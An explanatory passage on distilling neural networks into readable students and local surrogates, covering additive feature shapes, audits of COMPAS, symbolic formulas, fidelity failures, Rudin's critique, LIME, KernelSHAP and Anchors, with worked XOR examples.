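A plot of h1 shows how the student's output changes over the whole range of x1. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) call such a plot a feature shape. They fit all the shapes at once by minimising the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's. For a classifier, they match the scores that go into softmax, not the probabilities.

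They checked the method with a network for pneumonia patients. Before training it, they sorted continuous measurements, such as breathing rate, into bins, so the network's output could change only at the bin edges. The student received the original measurements and the network's outputs, but not the bins. Its feature shapes still had steps at the bin edges, which is good evidence that a feature shape can show something real about the teacher.

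The same study measured fidelity on five tabular datasets. For loan scores, the student predicted the network's output with a root-mean-square error of about 1.7, compared with 3.85 for an explanation built from partial dependence plots. For bicycle rentals, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.92 for the student and 0.94 for the partial dependence explanation.

An additive student has no direct way to represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. XOR consists entirely of interaction, so the best additive student for network A on the four binary inputs has two flat curves and always returns 0.5. Adding a term h12(x1, x2) for the pair makes the student exact. Tan and colleagues mostly leave such terms out because the student is harder to read when it no longer has one curve per feature.

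### Auditing risk scores with two students

Auditors often can't query a model and have only a file of its past scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) handles this case by training two additive models on the same people and features. The *mimic model* predicts the scores, and the *outcome model* predicts what actually happened. Because both are additive, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher for some age group, the score probably assigns that group more risk than the outcomes justify.

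The first tests used scores with known rules. One score gave New York police stops 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other circumstances. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave 0 to everything else. The data for a Chicago police score had 16 features, and the police said the score used 8 of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other 8, which included race and sex, even though some of them were useful to the outcome model.

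For COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting rearrest, the mimic and outcome models showed similar effects for the number of prior offences but different effects for age. COMPAS appeared to treat people aged 18 and 19 as low risk, while the outcomes put the youngest people among the riskiest. The mimic model also rated African Americans as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the outcomes warranted, and it overstated the risk for women. *Distill-and-Compare* adds that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

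This describes COMPAS only to the extent that the mimic model reproduces its scores, and it reproduced them poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest, which is far more flexible, did no better, so the additive form did not cause the error. Too little data was not the cause either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the dataset. If so, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.13) and a correlation close to zero for the other three scores in the study. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model therefore also applies to the mimic model. A missing feature correlated with race could produce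 the mimic model's race curve, even if COMPAS does not take race as an input.

### Formulas as students

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of data. The usual method keeps a population of equations, alters and combines them at random, and favours those that are short and accurate. The search becomes unmanageable with many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this problem in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) by distilling a network one component at a time.

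Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles. One component computes a list of numbers, called a message, for a pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second component turns the total into that particle's acceleration. Forces on a particle add up the same way in Newtonian mechanics, so a message might correspond to a force. After training, they recorded each component's inputs and outputs, fitted a formula to them, and replaced the component with the formula. If each of the two components has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both formulas together means considering 10^18 combinations, while searching for them separately means considering only 2 billion candidates.

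Whether the messages were readable depended on how the network was trained. Readability was measured with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. When messages had 100 numbers and no constraint, the true forces explained almost none of their content, with an R² of at most 0.036. A penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero raised R² to between 0.977 and 1 for springs and two gravity-like forces, but it failed for electric charges. Limiting messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, made the messages readable for all of these forces. An ordinary network that has already been trained may therefore not have parts that are this easy to read.

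In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned the procedure into a software package that works on any component of a network built in PyTorch, a common programming library. The package returns a series of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and by default picks the one where extra length reduces the error most. In their own test with particles, they looked for eight formulas, two for each of four forces. They recovered the right form for all eight when training gradually removed unneeded message numbers, and for four without any constraint.

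Some of these formulas lacked the mass of the particle on which the force acts, because the network can pass accelerations in its messages just as well as forces, and that mass cancels out of the acceleration. In these cases the student reproduced how the network divides the calculation among its parts, which differs from how a textbook divides it.

In other cases, a formula is useful because it differs from the network it was distilled from. Cranmer and colleagues extracted a new formula for how dark matter concentrates, and it predicted off-distribution data better than the network did. In *SymTorch*, formulas for a chaotic system had nearly twice the network's squared error on the stretch of data held back for testing, but lower error over 200 new trajectories. A physicist would count that as a success, but wherever the formulas predict those trajectories better than the network does,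 they describe the network inaccurately.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer also fitted formulas to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. For the product of two three-digit numbers x0 and x1, the selected formula was x1·(x0 + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0))). With x0 = 200 and x1 = 300, this gives about 60,010 instead of 60,000. It is plausible that the model multiplies with small errors, as the formula implies, but the sine is unlikely to describe a step in the model's calculation. The plain product was also a candidate, but it scored worse on the trade-off between length and error.

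They then replaced whole feed-forward layers of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with eight formulas each. Replacing four of its 28 layers made the model 9.8% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 3 points. The inputs to these formulas are 32 unnamed mixtures of the layer's activations with no obvious meaning, so this use of distillation is closer to its old purpose of compression than to explanation.

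A formula may also match the teacher badly because the teacher's output changes too steeply with its inputs. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, measured this steepness on California house prices. It averaged 34.9 for the network and 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data. They then added a penalty on steepness to the teacher's training before distilling the teacher. Over 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each, this raised the student's R² on the test data by 0.053 on average. A penalty on the network's weights, which takes less computation, raised it by 0.036.

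The gain was uneven. For a dataset on fuel consumption, R² rose from 0.749 to 0.762, while for one on football players it rose from 0.111 to 0.335, which is still poor. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. The method also requires a new teacher, so it doesn't help explain a network already in use. The new teacher may also be less accurate, as on the house prices, where a moderate penalty lowered the network's own R² from 0.77 to 0.56.

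### Students made of logic gates

A differentiable logic network compares each measurement with a threshold, passes the yes-or-no results through gates such as AND and OR, and counts the votes for each class. The gates and wiring can take intermediate values during training, but after training each gate becomes an ordinary logic gate. XOR is one of the 16 possible two-input gates, so a single gate reproduces network A on the binary inputs.

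Differentiable logic networks are hard to train because the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried to strengthen it with soft targets, using essentially the loss of Hinton and colleagues. They tested four versions of distillation on 20 tabular datasets. When they took the best version for each dataset, distillation improved accuracy on 17 of them, by up to 15.55 percentage points. But this gave distillation four chances to beat the undistilled network on each dataset, and each version on its own did so on only 9 to 11 of the 20.

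The student models can be very easy to follow. One that diagnoses hepatitis C uses 4 of the 12 available measurements. For one patient, it counted 8 votes for disease and 7 for health. Suh and Jha traced the votes for disease back to thresholds on three liver enzymes.

It is less clear how much readers can learn about the teacher from such a trace, because Suh and Jha report only accuracy, averaged so that every class counts equally. On two datasets, the best student was more accurate than both the undistilled network and the teacher, which they take as a sign that soft targets do more than pass on the teacher's decisions. On a set of printed letters, the teacher scored 97.00% and the best student 75.46%. With each letter of the alphabet weighted equally, that student must disagree with its teacher at least 21.5% of the time, even if its gates are easy to trace.

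## What does a distilled model leave out?

The tree that reproduces network A on the four binary inputs tests whether x1 is above 0.5, then whether x2 is. It returns 1 when exactly one of them is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Network B gives the same four outputs as A, so the tree has 100% fidelity to both networks. Someone given only the tree could not tell which network it came from, or whether that network subtracts its inputs or adds them.

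Other inputs separate all three models:

| Input | Tree distilled from A | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The tree is wrong about both networks at (2, 1). At (0.6, 0.4) it matches B, although it was distilled from A. If every point with both inputs between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the tree's average error is one third for each network. Its errors are larger for A where exactly one input is above 0.5, and larger for B where both or neither are.

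The tree therefore leaves out how the network computes its outputs. Its fidelity score also applies only to the inputs used to compare it with the network. Distilling larger models has both problems, and the student often fails to match the teacher even on ordinary test data.

### Students that could match the teacher but don't

A small tree may fail to copy a network because it is too limited. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out that explanation by giving some students the same architecture as their teachers, so that a perfect copy was possible.

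With enough training examples, a student distilled on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even with extra synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

Even these figures overstate how closely students copy their teachers. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different, independently trained teacher. In many cases, those students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own student did. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from the models classifying the same images correctly, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without this kind of control.

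They traced the failure mainly to optimization. A student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. They then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 37.5% of the teacher's weights in the blend, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but with 25% the student still settled on a worse solution. The student could therefore represent a close copy of the teacher, but training from a random start did not find it. The tree learner that stops at a single leaf on XOR has a similar problem, although trees learn by a different procedure. Low fidelity alone is therefore not evidence that the teacher is too complicated for the student's form.

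In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the teacher's architecture again never reached 100% agreement with their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brought student language models closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this closeness had no statistically significant correlation with how well the students performed. A student's good test score is therefore poor evidence that it resembles its teacher.

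### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets. The models had to predict which of 20 types of bracket closes next, with up to 10 levels of nesting. They were almost perfect on new bracket patterns and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

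Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model's attention, as researchers commonly do before interpreting it. One method compressed the vectors that determine attention into as few as four dimensions. On familiar patterns, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, it differed considerably, making errors where the original was right. They suggest that the compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer detail that the model needs in unfamiliar cases.

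Another method put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position. This version matched the original except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher would underestimate the original's accuracy on new patterns by relying on the compressed version, and overestimate its accuracy on deeper strings by relying on the single-position version.

The gap also appeared in models that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, simplified versions matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was repeating a name from earlier in the code, where agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no such gap, so unfamiliar input doesn't always reduce agreement.

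Each of these simplified models is the original network with one component altered, not a distilled student. That makes the result more worrying for distillation. A decision tree keeps none of the network's components, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the network on new kinds of input.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested linear surrogates of neural networks. One network was trained to predict California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% by income. Its surrogate explained about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs both in those areas and in the richest tenth, but only 28.9% in the poorest tenth. A single overall figure would have hidden this drop.

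In Eshbaugh's other example, on medical insurance costs, the surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%. The surrogate approximates most of the network's outputs fairly well, but it misses the behaviour that makes the network more accurate than the linear model, so it can't explain why the network is better.

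### Same task, different mechanism

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internals of GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, with those of its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. Both models can continue a number sequence scattered through a text. Haskins and Adams disabled components one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the right number fell.

Both models have an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) that detects the numbers. Disabling it reduced GPT-2's preference for the right answer by 33% and DistilGPT2's by 88%. Disabling the head that carries the numbers to the end of the text reduced the preference by 42% in GPT-2 and 73% in DistilGPT2. DistilGPT2 had also merged the work of two GPT-2 layers into one, and it had no counterpart to a GPT-2 head that detects similar items. Someone who studied DistilGPT2 to learn about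 GPT-2 would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 depends almost entirely on one head to detect numbers.

Haskins and Adams found similar patterns in two other pairs of models, including Llama models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. They also argue that models with similar performance can work differently inside. Their BERT pair was closer in performance than the GPT-2 pair, but less similar inside by their measure. However, the BERT student on average preferred the wrong number, so it had not really kept its teacher's ability, which weakens the comparison.

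A student can be trained to match its teacher's mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term to the student's training objective that aligns its internal components with the teacher's, and the resulting students used mechanisms closer to their teachers'. This requires access to the teacher's internals and a student with components that can correspond to them, unlike a decision tree, which has no attention heads to align.

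### Which attributions survive?

A student might still rely on the same parts of the input as its teacher, even if its mechanism is different. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, tested this by distilling ResNet-152, a large image classifier, into the smaller ResNet-34 and comparing the result with an undistilled ResNet-34. For each model, they made coarse heatmaps with Grad-CAM and detailed ones with Guided Grad-CAM, and measured what share of the heat fell inside outlines people drew around the objects.

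Czufarow and Babin tried five combinations of temperature and soft-target weight. The detailed maps got worse in all five, with 8% to 20.5% less of their heat on the object. The coarse maps improved by 4% and 6% in two settings and got worse by 8% to 16% in the other three. The soft-target weight mattered more than the temperature. At a weight of 0.9, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.6% and every heatmap measure declined. They conclude that distillation transfers which regions a model relies on more readily than the pixel-level detail.

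The evidence for the coarse maps is weak because the baseline, an undistilled ResNet-34, scores 0.0915 in this experiment but 0.063 elsewhere in the same study. A distilled student that scores about 0.083 is a 32% improvement over the lower baseline, but nearly the same score is a 10% loss against the higher one. The decline in the detailed maps holds against both baselines.

A bigger problem is that the study compares the maps with object outlines, not with the teacher's own maps. This barely affects the conclusion about ResNet-34, because the teacher's detailed score was 0.339 and the student's moved further away from it. But a small vision transformer that learned from a larger one lost 54% of its detailed score and ended at 0.032, the same as its teacher's. By this measure the student got much worse, although it may have copied its teacher very well. These scores are averages, so the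 two models' maps may still differ on individual images.

Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026), in *Learning to Reason*, compared students with teachers directly, using time series such as the spectra of coffee beans. They replaced a stretch of each series with the corresponding stretch from an example of another class, and recorded how much the teacher's output changed. They then trained the student so that the same replacements changed its output by similar amounts. This training raised the agreement between student and teacher and the similarity of their importance maps.

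The method needs only the teacher's outputs. On XOR, every replacement it makes gives another binary input, so the student still could not learn whether its teacher adds or subtracts the two inputs.

### Many students with the same fidelity

Two different trees, one that tests x1 first and one that tests x2 first, reproduce network A exactly on the binary inputs. People often read the test at the top of a tree as the most important one, so they would conclude from the first tree that x1 matters most to the network and from the second that x2 does.

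Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, used medical data to measure how often distilling the same teacher produces different trees. They trained one random forest as the teacher and distilled it 100 times into trees at most three levels deep, each time with a new sample of 1,000 artificial patients. On mammography data, the most common tree structure appeared in 44% of the runs and the next in 20%. Some trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and others on whether it had a well-defined margin. On another breast cancer dataset, the most common structure appeared in only 11% of the runs.

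The teacher was the same every time, so these differences came from the artificial samples. Zhou and colleagues reduced them by estimating how likely a fresh sample would be to produce a different tree, and enlarging the sample until that chance fell below 5% or the sample reached 100,000. The most common structures then appeared in 100% and 94% of runs. This makes the result reproducible but not necessarily faithful, because a large enough sample will reliably yield the slightly better of two trees even when the other describes the teacher nearly as well.

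Researchers call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting attributions for the same system. *Position* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to report each feature's importance as a range over the whole set. For the XOR trees, a reader could safely conclude that the output depends on both inputs, but not that either one comes first.

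A company can also choose a student dishonestly. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that it could select a high-fidelity student that looks considerably fairer than its teacher.

### Rudin's argument, and some replies

Rudin thinks that people should not use approximations to explain models that make high-stakes decisions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation, in the usual sense, is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the original does.
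2. If it were completely faithful to the original, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
3. If it is not, it is wrong for some inputs. A model with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time.
4. Someone who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust it, or whether to trust the original.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that are readable in the first place.

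The last step also requires that a good enough readable model exists. Rudin cites a list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, adds a theoretical argument that, under weak assumptions, a large set of almost equally accurate models must contain a simple one. This is quite persuasive for tables of meaningful features, but less so for images, where Frosst and Hinton's soft trees remained much less accurate than their teachers.

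Step 2 assumes that perfect fidelity guarantees faithfulness, which it doesn't. But the step holds for someone who only wants predictions, and some people do replace the teacher with the distilled model. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distilled a forest that used an 88-question depression survey into a tree that asks at most five questions, with 90% consistency. They point out that if the tree makes the predictions, it is a reasonable explanation of them, even if chance partly determined its structure. But a tree meant to explain the forest has to be reproducible.

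An auditor's position is different because an audit concerns the model in use. If a bank uses a network to decide on loans, the network still matters even if a student copies it perfectly, because the bank will go on using it. The auditor also cannot simply demand a readable model. Aïvodji and colleagues note that readable design needs the cooperation of whoever trains the model, while an outsider can build a surrogate without it. Auditors should build the student themselves, since the audited company could choose one that makes its network look better than it is.

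Steps 3 and 4 are too strong as claims about outputs. An auditor who can query the network can check whether a case falls in the wrong tenth by running both models on it, and discard the explanation if their answers differ. Errors can also be useful if someone reports where they occur, as Eshbaugh did for different income levels. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which concerns local surrogates, recommends keeping the average fidelity score but also checking the regions that matter for the intended use.

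These checks don't help when both models give the same answer for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model that doesn't. This is the stronger part of the objection, and measuring fidelity can't resolve it. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The tree distilled from A is a correct summary of four predictions, and an auditor could use it as one.

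The harm a misleading explanation can do also depends on where it is used. *Position* mentions that research on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, let people test ideas about the game, such as how to respond to different openings. A misleading explanation does less harm in chess because players can try the idea on a board. Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, where a mistake may affect a patient or a prisoner before anyone catches it.

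Another response to step 3 is to have the student cover fewer inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the range of inputs it is supposed to describe. Reducing the coverage makes it easier for a simple model to fit well. For instance, when x2 is 0 and x1 is not negative, network A's output is just x1, which a straight line reproduces perfectly.

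## How does a local surrogate explain a single prediction?

A straight line can fit network A exactly on part of its inputs, though not on all of them. Local surrogate methods similarly assume that a network too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one input. They fit a small model to the network's outputs on altered versions of that input, and the small model serves as an explanation of that one prediction. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in the form of the small model. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a weighted sum, while Anchors and LORE produce if-then rules.

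### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Each part gets a flag, which is 1 when the part is on and 0 when it is off.
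2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. An "off" word disappears from the text, and an "off" patch turns grey.
3. It runs every copy through the network and records the score for the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from the flags, using only a few of the parts. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

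The parts can differ from the network's own inputs. A language model may convert each word into hundreds of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but LIME uses only whether the word is present.

Formally, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g matches the network near the input x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

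π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of flags, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. The function π is an exponential kernel whose width σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω so that an explanation can use at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. They then refit the coefficients of the chosen parts by weighted least squares.

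A positive coefficient means that the surrogate's score rises when that part of the input is present. In one example, the image classifier Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the patches that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard. The mistake is understandable, and a developer can learn more from those patches than from the wrong label alone.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so switching patches on and off can't reveal its effect on the label.

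### Fitting network A at (1, 0)

Network A returns 1 at (1, 0). Suppose that switching a feature "off" means flipping it to the other binary value, so x1 becomes 0 and x2 becomes 1. The altered copies are then the four binary inputs, and the calculation below uses each one once instead of sampling them at random.

Knab and colleagues measure distance between the lists of flags, so D² is the number of parts that are off. Each part switched off therefore multiplies the weight by a = exp(−1/σ²). The point itself has weight 1, each one-step neighbour has weight a, and the opposite corner (0, 1) has weight a².

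With these weights, the coefficient of x1 is the weighted average output when x1 is 1, minus the weighted average output when x1 is 0:

- When x1 is 1, the outputs are 1 (weight 1) and 0 (weight a), so the average is 1/(1 + a).
- When x1 is 0, the outputs are 0 (weight a) and 1 (weight a²), so the average is a/(1 + a).

The slope is therefore +(1 − a)/(1 + a) for x1 and, by the same reasoning, −(1 − a)/(1 + a) for x2.

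| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for x1 | +0.82 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Slope for x2 | −0.82 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Surrogate at (1, 0), where A returns 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where A returns 0 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate at (0, 1), where A returns 1 | −0.65 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

When a is close to 0, the slopes approach 1 and −1, which are the network's slopes at (1, 0). When a is 1, every input counts equally and the surrogate is flat, like the best additive student for XOR. Every column uses the same network, and each surrogate is the best linear fit for its weights. A reader can't interpret a slope of 0.33 for x1 without knowing the kernel width.

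None of the three columns shows that the effect of x1 depends on x2. With a = 0.1, the surrogate nearly matches the network at the point being explained, but at the opposite corner it returns −0.65 where the network returns 1. LIME's framework also allows other surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a tree, on the grounds that a surrogate needs enough capacity to follow the network's local boundary. A two-level tree would match all four outputs here for any value of a.

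### Does LIME find what the model uses?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions (linear classifiers that use few words) to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and made sure that each prediction depended on at most ten words. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is better evidence of faithfulness than fidelity alone, because the explanations could be checked against the words the models used. However, the models were much simpler than the networks LIME is usually applied to.

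The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" used a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Its training set had only 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer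 mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the change was large. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without the explanations, and nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. The fault, unlike the sepia tone, was also easy to show by highlighting part of a picture.

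Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built the fault into this classifier to see whether people would notice it, although the survey by Guidotti and colleagues lists the classifier as an example of an accidental artifact in training data. The experiment shows that an explanation can expose a background effect, but not how often such effects arise by accident.

One classifier in the same study had an accidental fault. It separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and classifiers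 retrained without those words did better on the web pages.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel is a reasonable guess about what should count as close, and a different kernel gives different coefficients, as the fits to network A show. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead looked for weights that follow from stated requirements. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives each part of the input its Shapley value, which game theorists devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members.

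To calculate Shapley values, start from a *baseline*, an input that stands for "nothing is known yet". Switch the parts to their actual values one at a time, and credit each part with the change in output that it causes. The credit can depend on the order, so average it over every possible order. For M parts this gives

φ_i = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]·[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out part i. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the network's output when the parts in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

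Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one score per part, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores and the baseline output add up to the network's output.
- *Missingness*: a part that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

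LIME lacks local accuracy. With a = 0.5, its surrogate for network A returns 0.78 at (1, 0), and the network returns 1.

KernelSHAP calculates the Shapley values with the same kind of regression as LIME, but drops the complexity penalty and replaces the exponential kernel. A copy with s of its M parts on has the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. With four parts, a copy with one or three parts on has a weight of 1/4, and a copy with two parts on has 1/8. The weight is infinite when all the parts are on or all are off, so the surrogate has to match the network exactly on the original input and on the baseline. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two requirements as constraints, which keeps infinite numbers out of the calculation. LIME, by contrast, gives its smallest weight to the copy with everything switched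 off.

The link between regression and Shapley values predates KernelSHAP, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits it to a 1988 theorem by Charnes and colleagues. An exact solution for M parts needs the network's output for all 2^M combinations, over a million for 20 parts, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends sampling so that every number of "on" parts is equally likely. It also fits products of flags as well as single flags.

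### Network A under two baselines

KernelSHAP's attributions for network A at (1, 0) depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the output starts at 0. Changing x1 to its actual value gives (1, 0), where the output is 1. Changing x2 to its actual value has no effect, because its actual and baseline values are both 0. The order of the changes therefore doesn't matter, and the attributions are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

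Now take (0, 1) as the baseline, so that the altered copies are the four binary inputs again:

| Order | Outputs along the way | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 1, 0, 1 | −1 | +1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both shares are 0, which correctly divides the difference between the two outputs, since A returns 1 at both the baseline and the input. But changing either input alone turns the output to 0, so the zero shares don't mean that the network ignores its inputs. LIME uses the same four inputs and finds slopes of +0.82 and −0.82 when a is 0.1. The regressions differ only in how much they weight each input, especially the opposite corner.

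A regression with a product term shows the cancellation. If z1 and z2 are the flags, the output under this baseline is exactly 1 − z1 − z2 + 2·z1·z2. Each input on its own lowers the output by 1, and the product term adds 2 when both flags are 1. Shapley values split that 2 equally between the inputs, so each input's value is −1 + 1 = 0.

In an experiment with a similar rule, Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with one symptom, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME's coefficients, both in this experiment and in another where 52 people divided a prize. But the participants already knew the rule. Someone who saw only the two Shapley values would naturally assume that each symptom adds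 1 to the score, and would not guess that a patient with just a cough scores 5.

Real applications rarely have an obvious baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "absent". An absent feature can take a fixed value, any value from the data regardless of the other features (the marginal version), or only values consistent with the features still present (the conditional version). Suppose the features are a patient's age and number of grandchildren. The marginal version will query the network about ten-year-olds with four grandchildren. The conditional version avoids such patients, but it requires an estimate of how the two features are related.

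The marginal and conditional versions give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but generally different ones otherwise. Lundberg and Lee define their values by the conditional version, then assume independence to make the calculation practical. So when features are correlated, KernelSHAP's usual output may differ from the values they define. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes such scores to report the baseline and the meaning of "absent". That seems right, since network A's shares can't be interpreted without them.

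### Anchors: what is enough for this prediction?

A reader can't tell from a list of coefficients which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a classifier that labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gave "not" a positive coefficient. A reader could conclude that "not" generally makes a review more positive, which is wrong for "not good".

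An anchor is a rule that is enough, on its own, to keep the prediction the same nearly every time. In this example it is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', predict positive". Two numbers describe an anchor:

- *Precision* is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same answer as for the original. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%.
- *Coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

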